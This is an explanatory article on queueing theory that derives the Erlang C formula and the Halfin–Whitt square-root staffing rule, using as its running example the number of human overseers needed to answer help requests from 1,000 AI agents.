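# Square-root safety staffing: how many people a large help queue needs

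## Offered load, busy servers and the Erlang C formula

Square-root safety staffing is a rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, for deciding how many people a help desk or similar team needs on duty. Requests reach such a team at random moments and take unequal times to answer, so a team just large enough for the average amount of work falls behind whenever chance brings a busy spell. The rule adds a safety margin proportional to the square root of the average work. If the work would occupy R people on average, the team should have

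s = R + β√R

people on duty, where β is a multiple that the planner picks. A larger β buys shorter waits at the price of more idle time. With β = 1, an average load of 100 calls for 110 people and an average load of 10,000 calls for 10,100. The margin falls from 10% of the load to 1%, yet about the same share of requests has to wait in both teams.

Most of the theory developed around telephone exchanges and call centres. In call-centre papers, an "agent" is the human who takes the call. Below, "agent" always means an AI agent. The person who answers is a "server", or an "overseer" when the requests come from AI agents.

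### A load of 100

Suppose 1,000 AI agents each ask a human overseer for help about once an hour, and an answer takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, on average. Then about 1,000 requests arrive every hour, and answering them takes about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 hours of work. The offered load, R, is the request rate multiplied by the mean answering time, so here it is about 100. It equals the average number of overseers who would be busy if no request ever had to wait. R is dimensionless, but telephone engineers express it in erlangs.

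The answering time has to include everything that keeps the server from taking the next request. *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, lecture notes from a service engineering course at the Technion in Israel, describes a US telephone retailer that took 416 calls in one half-hour. Calls lasted 3 minutes 49 seconds on average, and the paperwork afterward took another 26 seconds, so each call took 4 minutes 15 seconds of a server's time. That is 1,768 minutes of work in 30 minutes, a load of 59. The retailer had 94 people on duty, so they were busy 63% of the time. This share is the utilization, ρ = R/s.

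The 1,000 agents need more than 90 overseers. Ninety can answer only 900 of the 1,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 100 requests every hour. After eight hours, 800 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 53 minutes.

The case for exactly 100 looks better, since work now arrives no faster than the team can do it. The trouble is that nobody can store an overseer's time. When requests happen to come slowly, some overseers sit idle and those minutes are lost. When requests come quickly a queue builds up, and the team has no spare capacity with which to work it off. So the slow spells do not pay for the fast ones. If a shift begins with all 100 overseers busy and nobody waiting, nearly 90 requests on average are waiting eight hours later, and the average roughly doubles each time the elapsed time quadruples. It never settles. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, in their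 2003 survey of call-centre research, state the general condition: the queue has a long-run average only if s is strictly greater than R. (An agent that stops work while it waits asks for nothing more in the meantime, which does cap the queue; the basic model leaves this out.)

With 101 overseers the queue settles, but the average wait is more than five minutes, almost as long as it takes to answer a question. Calculating this wait requires a model.

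### The assumptions

The standard model assumes Poisson arrivals, which means that a request has the same small chance of arriving in any short moment, whatever has happened before. Requests from many independent sources roughly follow this pattern if each source sends them rarely. In the example, an average of 100 requests arrive every six minutes, but about a sixth of these six-minute periods have 110 or more.

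The model assumes that answering times are exponential, which means that an answer already under way has the same chance of ending in the next minute however long it has lasted. If the mean is six minutes, half of all answers take less than about four minutes and one in twenty takes more than eighteen. Real answering times may not follow this pattern, but the assumption simplifies the mathematics because predictions then depend only on the number of requests present, not on when each answer began. Servers take waiting requests in order of arrival, and every request stays in the queue until a server takes it.

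One further tool, Little's law, holds far more widely than the model:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait.

If 1,000 requests arrive each hour and each waits three minutes, they add up to 50 hours of waiting per hour, so on average 50 requests are waiting at any moment. Sztrik (2021), in *Queueing Problems with Solutions*, uses Little's law in this way to calculate queue length from the mean wait. Applying the same law to requests being served gives the offered load, which is the average number in service and equals the arrival rate times the mean service time.

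### A count that moves by one

Queueing theorists call this model the M/M/s queue. Each M stands for "Markovian", meaning that the arrivals and the answering times are memoryless, and s is the number of servers. The state of the system is just k, the number of requests waiting or in service. An arrival raises k by one and a finished answer lowers it by one.

If we measure time in units of the mean answering time, R requests arrive per unit on average, and each busy server finishes an average of one request per unit. When k requests are present, the count goes up at rate R and down at rate k or s, whichever is smaller, because only s servers can work at once.

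Over a long period the count must step up from k to k + 1 as often as it steps down from k + 1 to k, since it cannot climb the same step twice without coming down in between. Technion's *Markov Jump-Process (MJP)* (1997) derives the long-run probabilities from this balance. Write π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on for the share of time that the system holds 0, 1, 2 requests. Then

R × πₖ = (number of servers busy at k + 1) × πₖ₊₁.

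With a load of R = 1 and s = 2 servers, the probabilities can be worked out by hand. The step between states 0 and 1 gives π₁ = π₀. In state 2 both servers are busy, so π₂ = ½π₁, and every later step halves the probability again. The probabilities are therefore in the proportions 1, 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which add up to 3, so π₀ = 1/3 and π₁ = 1/3. Both servers are busy for the remaining third of the time.

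The share of time that both servers are busy is also the share of requests that have to wait. This step needs Poisson arrivals. Such requests arrive independently of the state of the system, so the share that find it in a given state equals the share of time it spends in that state. If requests came in bursts, a larger share of them would find both servers busy.

The same steps with general R and s give the Erlang C formula for the delay probability. Let A = Rˢ/s! and D = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!. Then

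C(s, R) = A / (A + (1 − ρ)D).

For R = 1 and s = 2, A is ½, D is 2 and ρ is ½, so the formula gives ½ / (½ + 1), which is again one third.

### From the delay probability to the wait

Once all servers are busy, each additional waiting request is ρ times as likely as the one before. The average number waiting during such times is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals R/(s − R). At all other times nobody waits, so the overall average is C(s, R) × R/(s − R). Little's law divides this by the arrival rate, which is R in these units, and leaves

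mean wait = C(s, R) / (s − R), in mean answering times.

The mean wait covers all requests, including those that do not wait. Requests that do wait spend, on average, 1/(s − R) times the mean answering time in the queue. In the two-server case, the mean wait is a third of the mean answering time, or two minutes if answers take six minutes on average.

For the 1,000 agents the formulas give the following.

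| Overseers | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99% | 88% | 5 min 18 s | 88 |
| 102 | 98% | 78% | 2 min 20 s | 39 |
| 105 | 95% | 52% | 37 s | 10 |
| 110 | 91% | 24% | 9 s | 2.4 |

The first few people beyond the load account for most of the reduction in waiting. Going from 101 overseers to 105 cuts the mean wait by almost 90%, because it raises the spare capacity s − R from one person to five and also lowers the delay probability.

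With a fixed margin of one person, waits get longer as the load grows. Technion illustrates this with a Harvard case study of First National City Bank, where managers traditionally hired one more clerk whenever the daily load rose by one clerk's worth of transactions. Suppose a transaction takes 7 minutes 30 seconds and the bank always keeps one clerk more than the load. The mean wait is 2 minutes 30 seconds with 2 clerks (the hand-worked case above), 5:01 with 10, 6:18 with 51 and 7:04 with 451. When s − R is fixed at 1, the mean wait equals the delay probability times the answering time, and the delay probability rises with team size until nearly every request waits.

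Utilization alone does not determine how long requests wait. With one server who is busy 91% of the time, the average wait is ten times the average answering time, or an hour in the example, and only 9% of requests get an immediate answer. The 110 overseers in the table are just as busy, yet 76% of requests reach one of them immediately. Textbook intuition about busy systems comes largely from the single-server case, so it greatly overstates delays for a team of a hundred.

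Gans and colleagues call the M/M/s queue the simplest and most widely used model in call centres, where planners typically apply it to one half-hour at a time. They also call it an oversimplification for many uses, since real callers hang up, get busy signals and ring back. They plot average wait against utilization for 3,867 hours of 1999 at a relatively small call centre. The hourly points are widely scattered, but when neighbouring points are averaged, waits rise with utilization much as the formula predicts. These data support the general shape of the curve fairly well, but the scatter makes them rather weak support for using it to predict any single hour.

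Anyone who wants to check the table should not compute 100¹¹⁰ and 110! directly. Technion gives an easier route through the Erlang loss formula, or Erlang B, which is the chance that a request finds every server busy in a system with no queue, where such requests simply disappear. Start with B₀ = 1 and add one server at a time:

Bₙ = R × Bₙ₋₁ / (n + R × Bₙ₋₁).

After s steps, C(s, R) = Bₛ / (1 − ρ + ρBₛ). For R = 1 and two servers, the steps give B₀ = 1, B₁ = 1/2 and B₂ = 1/5, and the formula converts 1/5 into a delay probability of 1/3. For R = 100 and 110 servers, a spreadsheet column of 110 rows gives a loss probability of 2.7%, which the formula converts into a delay probability of 23.7%.

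Many papers set the mean answering time to 1, including *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, a survey by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017). The request rate λ then equals the offered load, written R here, and the staffing rule appears as s = λ + β√λ. When time is measured in hours, the example has λ = 1,000 an hour and R = 100, and a reader who put 1,000 into the rule with β = 1 would hire 1,032 overseers instead of 110.

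### Erlang, Jagerman, Halfin and Whitt

The formulas are named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company for twenty years. According to MacTutor's *Agner Krarup Erlang*, he showed in 1909 that telephone calls made at random follow the Poisson distribution, and in 1917 he published formulas for loss and waiting time that telephone companies in many countries, including the British Post Office, soon adopted.

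The square-root rule is nearly as old. Technion's *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002) summarizes a paper by Erlang, dated 1924, on how many circuits a telephone exchange should have. Erlang gave the rule as x = y + h√y, both for systems that lose calls and for systems that make them wait, and supported it with tables. The company had long used the rule, since 1913 according to Technion, but Erlang admitted that it had done so "without any absolute satisfactory statement of reasons".

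The theory came half a century later, in two steps. Telephone engineers needed quick, accurate values of the loss formula for very large groups of lines, partly for satellite links. This need was one motive for Jagerman's *Some Properties of the Erlang Loss Function* (1974). Technion credits Jagerman with showing that, in systems without a queue, the loss probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√s if and only if the number of lines, s, follows the square-root rule.

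In *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981), Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt solved the case where requests can wait in a queue. Mathematicians already had two ways to approximate a busy system. One held the number of servers fixed and pushed utilization towards 100%, so that almost every request waits. The other held utilization fixed and let the number of servers grow, so that almost none does. Halfin and Whitt thought neither described a typical working system, where some requests wait and others do not. They let the offered load R and the number of servers grow together while holding the delay probability fixed, which requires the number of servers to exceed the load by a multiple of √R.

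## Why the margin grows with the square root of the load

The safety margin has to match the size of chance surges, and a typical surge is about √R requests. If nobody ever had to wait, a load of 100 would keep between 90 and 110 people busy about 70% of the time, and a load of 10,000 would keep between 9,900 and 10,100 busy about as often. The load is a hundred times larger but the surges are only ten times larger, so the margin needs to grow only tenfold.

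### The size of a surge

The calculation is easiest with unlimited servers, so that every request gets one immediately. The balance between steps up and steps down still holds. The only change is that k + 1 requests now always keep k + 1 servers busy:

R × πₖ = (k + 1) × πₖ₊₁.

This gives π₁ = Rπ₀, π₂ = R²π₀/2, and in general πₖ = π₀Rᵏ/k!. The probabilities must add up to 1, so π₀ = e⁻ᴿ. They form the Poisson distribution with mean R. Its variance is also R, so its standard deviation, which measures the typical departure from the mean, is √R.

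The variance is only R because the load comes from many independent sources. The 1,000 AI agents can be split into 100 groups of ten. Each group produces a load of 1, and its number of requests in progress has mean 1 and variance 1. The groups are independent, so their variances add up to 100, and the standard deviation of the total is 10. It would be 100 if all the groups rose and fell together, but a surge in one group usually coincides with a lull in another. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare this to tossing coins. The number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5 in 100 tosses, and from 5,000 by about 50 in 10,000 tosses.

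A sum of many small independent counts also has a known shape. By the central limit theorem it is close to a normal distribution, the bell curve. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the area to the left of x. A staff of s = R + β√R lies β standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that at least s servers are busy is about

1 − Φ(β).

For β = 1, this probability is 16%. The exact Poisson chance of finding 110 or more requests in progress when the load is 100 is 17%, so the bell curve is already a good approximation at that size. The approximation does not depend on R, so a margin of one standard deviation gives about the same probability whether the load is 100 or 10,000. This is the idea behind the rule. Gans and colleagues note that people derived square-root staffing from unlimited-server arguments like this one long before they had a proof for real queues.

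### What happens above the line

With 110 overseers, the Erlang C formula gives a 24% probability of delay, 1.5 times the bell curve's estimate. The bell curve approximation is inaccurate when there are more requests than overseers.

Suppose a surge has brought the number of requests to 130. With unlimited servers, 130 people are at work. In one mean answering time they finish about 130 requests while 100 new ones arrive, so the surge shrinks at a rate of 30 per answering time. The real team of 110 people finishes only about 110, so the surge shrinks at a rate of 10. Surges are no more likely to start than with unlimited servers, but they take longer to clear, and everyone who arrives in the meantime has to wait.

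The balance equations show the same thing. With 110 overseers, a queue of any length is 91% as likely as a queue one request shorter. With unlimited servers, this ratio keeps falling as the number of requests grows, so that 131 requests are only 76% as likely as 130. The unlimited-server calculation therefore underestimates the probability of long queues.

The formula 1 − Φ(β) is right in one case. Technion considers a queue in which each waiting requester gives up at the same rate as each busy server finishes an answer. Waiting requests then leave the system at the same rate as those in service, so the total number present behaves exactly as if there were unlimited servers. This confirms that the error comes from the queue alone. If overseers must eventually answer every request, the calculation has to include the queue.

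### From the loss formula to the delay probability

The proof goes through the Erlang loss formula, which applies to a system without a queue. In such a system the balance is the same as with unlimited servers up to state s, and higher states never occur. The number of busy servers therefore follows a Poisson distribution cut off at s. If X is a Poisson variable with mean R, the loss probability is

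B = P(X = s) / P(X ≤ s).

Technion treats this rewriting as the key step because both parts now have simple approximations. The denominator is the chance that a Poisson variable is at most β standard deviations above its mean, which is about Φ(β) by the central limit theorem.

The numerator, P(X = s) = e⁻ᴿRˢ/s!, needs Stirling's formula for large factorials, s! ≈ √(2πs) × (s/e)ˢ. Substituting it gives

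P(X = s) ≈ exp(s − R + s ln ρ) / √(2πs).

Since ρ is close to 1, ln ρ is approximately −(1 − ρ) − ½(1 − ρ)². The first of these terms, multiplied by s, cancels s − R. What remains in the exponent is −½s(1 − ρ)², which equals −½(s − R)²/s and is therefore close to −½β². So

P(X = s) ≈ φ(β)/√s.

The same result has a simple picture. Measured in standard deviations, neighbouring whole numbers lie 1/√R apart, so the chance of hitting exactly s is roughly the height of the bell curve times a strip of that width. (For large systems √R and √s are practically interchangeable.)

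Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a loss probability of about φ(β)/(Φ(β)√s). For 110 servers and a load of 100, that is 0.242/(0.841 × 10.49), or 2.7%, which matches the exact value to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

The last step converts losses into delays with the formula C = B/(1 − ρ + ρB). The share of idle time, 1 − ρ, is about β/√s. The loss probability is also a constant divided by √s, and ρ is nearly 1. So √s appears in every term and cancels, leaving

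g(β) = 1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)).

This is the Halfin–Whitt function, the value that the delay probability approaches as the team grows. For β = 1, Φ(β)/φ(β) is 0.841/0.242, or 3.48, so g is 1/(1 + 3.48), or 22%.

The formula also shows how far off the unlimited-server answer was. The states with a free server still have a combined weight of about Φ(β). The state with all servers busy and nobody waiting has weight φ(β)/√s, and each further state has ρ times the weight of the one before. The combined weight of these busy states is φ(β)/√s times 1/(1 − ρ), which comes to φ(β)/β. The queue therefore replaces the bell curve's tail, 1 − Φ(β), with the heavier tail φ(β)/β. For β = 1, the tail grows from 0.159 to 0.242. Dividing 0.242 by the new total, 0.242 + 0.841, again gives a 22% chance of waiting.

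The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is 11 at a load of 100 and 101 at a load of 10,000. The larger team is in any one state about a tenth as often, but the combined probability of its queueing states, relative to that of the first queueing state, is about ten times as large, so the delay probability hardly changes.

| β | Delay probability with unlimited-server approximation, 1 − Φ(β) | Delay probability with a queue, g(β) |
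|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.7% |

When the margin is thin, the queue nearly doubles the delay probability. At β = 2 it raises the probability by less than a fifth, because queues are then rare and short. As β rises from 0, g(β) falls continuously from 1 towards 0, so each delay probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one β.

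### Loads from 1 to 10,000

The next table applies the exact Erlang C formula to teams with β = 1. Answers take six minutes on average.

| Load, R | Staff, s | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 120 s |
| 9 | 12 | 75% | 26.6% | 32 s |
| 25 | 30 | 83% | 25.0% | 18 s |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 23.7% | 8.5 s |
| 400 | 420 | 95% | 23.0% | 4.1 s |
| 2,500 | 2,550 | 98% | 22.6% | 1.6 s |
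| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 22.5% | 0.8 s |

As the load grows more than a thousandfold from 9, the delay probability changes by only about four percentage points, while the share of time servers sit idle drops from 25% to 1%.

Because the delay probability is nearly constant and the margin is β√R, the mean wait C(s, R)/(s − R) is about g(β)/(β√R). Quadrupling the load therefore roughly halves the wait. Requests that have to wait spend an average of 36 seconds in the queue at a load of 100 and 3.6 seconds at a load of 10,000.

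The average queue grows from 2.4 requests at a load of 100 to about 22 at a load of 10,000. But the larger team finishes about 28 requests a second, so it gets through those 22 in less than a second. A manager who sees only the number waiting might miss this and think the larger team is doing worse.

In the table, the exact delay probability is always above the limit of 22.3% and falls towards it as the load grows. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, proved that this happens for every positive β, as Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart had conjectured. The proof expresses 1/C as the average of Yᵝ, where Y is a random quantity that tends to be larger when the load is larger. D'Auria could not find a physical meaning for Y, so the proof offers little intuition for the pattern. The pattern is less simple if the planner fixes the staff first and sets the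 load at s − β√s.

The result means that the true share of requests that wait is always slightly higher than g(β), so a plan based on g(β) slightly underestimates waiting. In the table, the difference appears small for teams of a hundred or more. A later section measures it for small teams.

### Why only a square-root margin works

The argument so far shows that a square-root margin is enough to keep the delay probability between 0 and 1. Halfin and Whitt's theorem shows that such a margin is also necessary. As the system grows, the delay probability approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if √s(1 − ρ) approaches a positive constant β, and that value is g(β). The condition on √s(1 − ρ) is another form of the staffing rule.

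The converse holds because adding servers always lowers the delay probability and g(β) covers the whole range from 1 to 0. If the margin grows faster than √R, it eventually exceeds 2√R, after which the delay probability is at most about 2.7%. Later it exceeds 3√R, and the delay probability is at most about 0.15%. The same reasoning works for every multiple of √R, so the delay probability goes to 0. If the margin grows more slowly than √R, it eventually drops below 0.1√R, and at least 88% of requests wait. It later drops below 0.01√R, and eventually below any positive multiple of √R, so the delay probability goes to 1.

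A margin could also keep swinging between, say, 0.5√R and 2√R as the load grows. The delay probability would then keep swinging between about 50% and 3%, so the theorem requires √s(1 − ρ) to approach a single number.

Technion's *QED Q's* (2005), a lecture on call centres, presents the theorem from the viewpoints of a customer, a server and a manager. The customer's probability of delay is between 0 and 1, the server is idle for a share of about β/√s of the time, and the manager needs a staff of R + β√R. Any one of these implies the other two. For example, if 400 overseers are busy 95% of the time, β is about 0.05 × √400, or 1. About 22% of requests should then be delayed, by about a twentieth of an answering time, or 18 seconds. If the recorded figures are very different, the basic model does not fit that team.

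Unlike the derivation above, the theorem in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* allows the gaps between requests to follow distributions other than the exponential, though answering times must still be exponential. The formula for g(β) in this section is for Poisson arrivals.

### Three ways to grow

A team of 110 with a load of 100 has a margin of ten people, which equals both the square root of the load and 10% of the load. If the load grows to 10,000, the manager will get very different team sizes by keeping the margin at ten people, at the square root of the load, or at 10% of the load.

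| Margin | Staff at R = 10,000 | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 people | 10,010 | 99.9% | 88% | 32 s |
| √R | 10,100 | 99.0% | 22% | 0.8 s |
| 10% of R | 11,000 | 90.9% | practically none | practically 0 |

A margin of ten people equals one standard deviation at a load of 100 but only a tenth of one at a load of 10,000. A constant margin therefore becomes negligible relative to the surges, and nearly everyone waits. The mean wait rises with the load, from 8.5 seconds towards 36, as it did at the bank that always kept one spare clerk. Queueing theorists call this growth plan efficiency-driven because it pushes utilization towards 100% as fast as possible.

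In a quality-driven plan, the margin grows in proportion to the load, from one standard deviation to ten. Almost no surge is that large, so practically nobody waits, but on average 1,000 of the 11,000 overseers are idle, the same 9% as in the small team.

The square-root margin stays at one standard deviation and defines the quality-and-efficiency-driven, or QED, regime. It needs 90 more people than the constant margin, which is less than 1% of the staff, and those people cut the share of requests that wait from 88% to 22%. The proportional margin needs another 900 people to remove the remaining delays, which average less than a second. Those 900 salaries are hard to justify unless even such short waits are very costly. In *Dimensioning Large Call Centers*, Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2004) distinguish the same three regimes but call the middle one "rationalized".

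A regime describes how a team grows, so a single team at one moment does not strictly belong to one. But people also use the names for single teams, based on whether nearly everyone, nearly no one or some fraction in between has to wait.

The 2005 Technion lecture uses the names in this looser way and applies all three to one team. The team starts with 100 people, who answer calls that last 3 minutes 45 seconds on average. At 800 calls an hour, they are busy half the time and every caller gets an immediate answer, so the team is quality-driven. At 1,585 calls an hour, they are busy 99.1% of the time, only 12% of callers get an immediate answer, and the mean wait is 3 minutes 34 seconds, so the team is efficiency-driven.

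In the lecture's next example, the rate rises by less than 1%, to 1,599 calls an hour, and the mean wait jumps to almost an hour. The load had been about one person below the staff, and the extra calls used up nearly all of that margin. With five more servers, the wait falls to 23 seconds, half the callers get an immediate answer, and the servers are still busy 95% of the time, which puts the team in the QED regime as the lecture defines it. This is a strong argument against planning with a margin of one or two people, because no forecast of the load is accurate to 1%.

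Real call centres operate in different regimes. Gans and colleagues describe a US catalogue retailer with about 95 people on duty for 765 calls in its peak hour. Staff were busy about 65% of the time and callers waited about a second, so this is a quality-driven operation. Their efficiency-driven examples, given without figures, are e-mail response and help desks that give free support to people who have already bought the product. Their QED example is a US health insurer with 12 call centres, where staff were busy 91% of the time and 40% of callers had to wait.

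They also quote Sze, who wrote in 1984 about teams of 100 to 300 telephone operators in the Bell System. In peak periods the operators were busy 90% to 95% of the time, yet only about half of the customers had to wait. The formula fits the smaller teams, since 100 operators at 95% utilization have a β of about 0.5 and should delay half of their customers. It fits the largest teams less well, because 300 operators at the same utilization should delay only a little over a quarter. Sze gives broad ranges, and the insurer's figures are daily averages that include some callers who hung up, so these examples are too coarse to test g(β). They do show that high utilization and many immediate answers occur together in practice.

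### Margins in between

The margin could grow at many other rates. For example, a margin of R⁰·⁴ people grows more slowly than the square root of the load, and a margin of R⁰·⁶ grows faster than the square root but more slowly than the load itself. Both push utilization towards 100% as the load grows.

*Some asymptotic properties of the Erlang-C formula in many-server limiting regimes* (Gopalakrishnan and Zhong, 2024) gives the limiting delay probability for all such margins. The probability approaches 1 if the margin grows more slowly than √R and 0 if it grows faster. So a manager cannot infer from utilization near 100% that most requests wait. With a margin of R⁰·⁶, utilization approaches 100% while the share of requests that wait approaches zero.

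The result also covers teams smaller than the load. If the shortfall is a multiple of √R, the Erlang C formula approaches a number greater than 1, which cannot be a probability. Gopalakrishnan and Zhong still find the result useful because the formula is part of the correct expression for systems where some requesters give up, and such systems can remain stable with too few servers. They use "efficiency-driven" only for overloaded teams whose load exceeds the staff by a fixed proportion. Most of the call-centre literature on the basic model uses the term for a small positive margin, as above, so its meaning depends on the paper.

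These limits can be very slow to appear. At a load of 10,000, a margin of R⁰·⁴ is 40 people, and nearly 60% of requests wait. For this margin, the effective β (the margin divided by √R) is 1/R⁰·¹, which falls to 0.1 only at a load of ten billion. Even then, 12% of requests would get an immediate answer. Above the square root, the limit arrives much sooner. A margin of R⁰·⁶ is 251 people at a load of 10,000, and fewer than 1% of requests wait. For a team of any realistic size, a planner will therefore learn more from calculating β from the actual margin than from asking which limit the team would eventually reach.

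## How queues form and clear under the rule

Delays come in bunches, which the 24% chance of delay does not show because it is a long-run average. With 110 overseers and a load of 100, there are about 24 spells an hour when every overseer is busy, lasting 36 seconds on average. Slightly more than half of these spells end before any request has to wait, because an overseer finishes an answer before the next request arrives. The 237 requests that wait in an average hour therefore fall into only about 11 spells, or roughly 21 per spell.

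Some spells last much longer than 36 seconds, because a queue shrinks slowly. About 17 requests arrive each minute and a fully busy team finishes about 18, so the queue loses fewer than two requests a minute on average. But with about 35 arrivals and finished answers a minute, random variation typically moves the change in the queue about √35, or 6, requests above or below that average. A queue long enough to last a full minute thus has more than a one-in-three chance of growing during that minute.

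### The number present as a diffusion

Let Q be the number of requests present, waiting or in service. Under the square-root rule Q stays near s and typically strays from it by some multiple of √s. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues therefore measure its distance from s in units of √s:

X = (Q − s)/√s.

With 110 overseers, one unit of X is about 10.5 requests, so 10 or 11 requests are waiting at X = 1, and 10 or 11 overseers are idle at X = −1.

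The drift of X is its average rate of change. Time is again in mean answering times, so R requests arrive per unit of time. If X is positive, all s servers are busy and finish s requests per unit, so X drifts at

(R − s)/√s, which approaches −β.

If X has a negative value x, only s + x√s servers are busy, and the drift is

(R − s − x√s)/√s, which approaches −β − x.

(Dividing the margin by √s instead of √R gives the 110 overseers a β of 0.95 instead of 1.)

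The random part of the change in X comes from individual arrivals and finished answers, each of which moves X by 1/√s. Over one answering time, there are about R arrivals and, since nearly all servers are busy, about s finished answers. Because R is close to s, this makes roughly 2s steps. The square of each step is 1/s, so the change in X over that time has a variance of about 2.

As the team grows, the steps become smaller and more frequent, and the path of X approaches a diffusion. A diffusion moves continuously but erratically, and its next move depends only on where it is now. Over a short time t, its change is roughly normal, with mean t times the drift and, here, variance 2t.

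Above zero, the team acts like one fast server that finishes an answer every 3.3 seconds. X follows a Brownian motion with a steady downward drift, −β, however long the queue is. Below zero, the team acts as if it had unlimited servers, and X follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The drift is zero at x = −β, where the number present equals the load, and it pulls X back more strongly the farther X is from that point. Halfin and Whitt, in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, describe their limits as hybrids of the two older kinds, and the combined process is now named after them.

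Browne and Whitt, in *Piecewise-Linear Diffusion Processes*, found that such approximations tend to be good when the difference between the arrival and departure rates is small relative to the departure rate. In the example, 100 requests arrive per answering time and the team usually finishes between 90 and 110 in that time, so the condition holds reasonably well.

The drift and the variance also determine how often X takes each value in the long run. Let m(x) be the drift and p(x) the probability density of X. The lecture slides *Queues in the Halfin-Whitt or QED regime* give the equation for how the density changes:

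∂p/∂t = −∂(mp)/∂x + ∂²p/∂x².

In the long run the density stops changing, and upward and downward movements across any point must cancel, just as the steps between k and k + 1 did in the Erlang C model. This requires p′ = mp, which has the solution

p(x) = p(0)e^(−βx) above zero,

p(x) = p(0)φ(x + β)/φ(β) below zero.

Below zero, the density is a bell curve that peaks at the load and is cut off where the last server becomes busy. Above zero, it falls exponentially. The area above zero is p(0)/β and the area below is p(0)Φ(β)/φ(β), so the share of time above zero is g(β), the same delay probability given by the Erlang formulas.

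The comparison with one fast server also holds for some answering times that are not exponential. In *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, Gamarnik and Momčilović (2007) studied answering times that can take any finite set of values, provided all are multiples of a common unit. They found that the probability of a long queue decays at the same exponential rate as for a single busy server.

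### How long requests wait

Suppose a request arrives when all 110 overseers are busy. If n requests are already waiting, the new one must wait for n + 1 answers to finish. The team finishes one every 3.3 seconds, so a request's place in the queue predicts its wait fairly well.

If a waiting request's place in the queue is unknown, its wait has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(s − R) answering times, or 36 seconds for 110 overseers. The probability that n requests are ahead of it is multiplied by ρ each time n rises by one, so n + 1 has a geometric distribution. This means that each time an answer finishes, the request has the same chance, 1 − ρ, of being next. Answers finish at rate s, so the request reaches an overseer at rate s(1 − ρ) = s − R, however long it has already waited. Virtamo's *Queueing Theory* uses the same geometric sum to show that the total time a request spends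 waiting and being served in a single-server queue is exponential.

The share of all requests that wait longer than t answering times is

C(s, R) × e^(−(s − R)t).

With 110 overseers, the share of requests that wait more than a minute is 0.237 × e^(−1.67), or about 4.5%, since one minute is a sixth of an answering time. About one request in 600 waits more than three minutes. An agent that asks eight questions in a shift has to wait in the queue for about two of them, and waits more than a minute about once every three shifts.

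The average wait over all requests is 8.5 seconds, but few requests wait close to that long. In the long run, 76% do not wait at all, 5% wait less than the average and 19% wait longer. If a request has already waited a minute and the agent that sent it does not know its place in the queue, the expected remaining wait is 36 seconds. Reporting only the average gives the wrong impression both to agents that get an immediate answer and to those that have to wait.

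A thinner margin increases the share of long waits more than the share of requests that wait at all. With 105 overseers, the share of requests that wait roughly doubles, to 52%, but the share that wait more than a minute rises fivefold, to 22%. The second share rises more because the average wait among requests that wait also doubles, to 72 seconds.

### How long a surge lasts

A queue of k requests takes k/(s − R) answering times to clear on average. With 110 overseers, the surge to 130 requests in the previous section leaves 20 waiting, and this queue takes 12 minutes on average to clear. The standard deviation is also about 12 minutes, so a manager who sees 20 requests waiting cannot predict closely when the queue will clear. If answering times are not exponential, the recovery time also depends on how long the current answers have taken so far. *Control and recovery from rare congestion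 events in a large multi-server system* (1997) gives approximations both with and without that information.

The relaxation time is a more general measure of persistence. Whatever state the team is in now, the probabilities for its later state approach their long-run values exponentially, at a rate called the spectral gap. The relaxation time is the inverse of this rate. Each relaxation time that passes leaves roughly 37% of the remaining difference from the long-run values.

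For a single server with arrival rate R and service rate s, the gap is (√s − √R)². Gamarnik and Goldberg (2010) proved in *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue* that a large team under the square-root rule has the same gap as long as β is below about 1.86. This gap equals (s − R)²/(√s + √R)², which is close to (s − R)²/4s and so to β²/4. The relaxation time is therefore about 4/β² answering times. For 110 overseers, the exact expression gives a relaxation time of 25 minutes.

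Over a time t, the drift moves X by βt, while random steps typically move it by √(2t). The drift becomes larger than the random movement only after 2/β² answering times, which is why the square of β appears. Halving β makes this time four times as long.

The behaviour changes above β = 1.86, where the gap is about 0.86 and the relaxation time is about seven minutes if answers take six. Beyond that, the gap rises only towards 1, its value for unlimited servers, and the relaxation time falls only towards six minutes. Extra overseers cannot speed up answers already in progress, and these now take longest to return to normal. Gamarnik and Goldberg point out that the range below 1.86 covers every team in which at least 4% of requests wait, which includes most teams of practical interest.

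The relaxation time under the rule hardly depends on the size of the team. When 10,100 overseers handle a load of 10,000, it is 24 minutes, almost the same as for a team of 110. Surges last about as long in the large team but do much less harm, because requests that wait spend an average of only 3.6 seconds in the queue. With a margin of ten people instead of 100 at that load, the relaxation time would be 40 hours.

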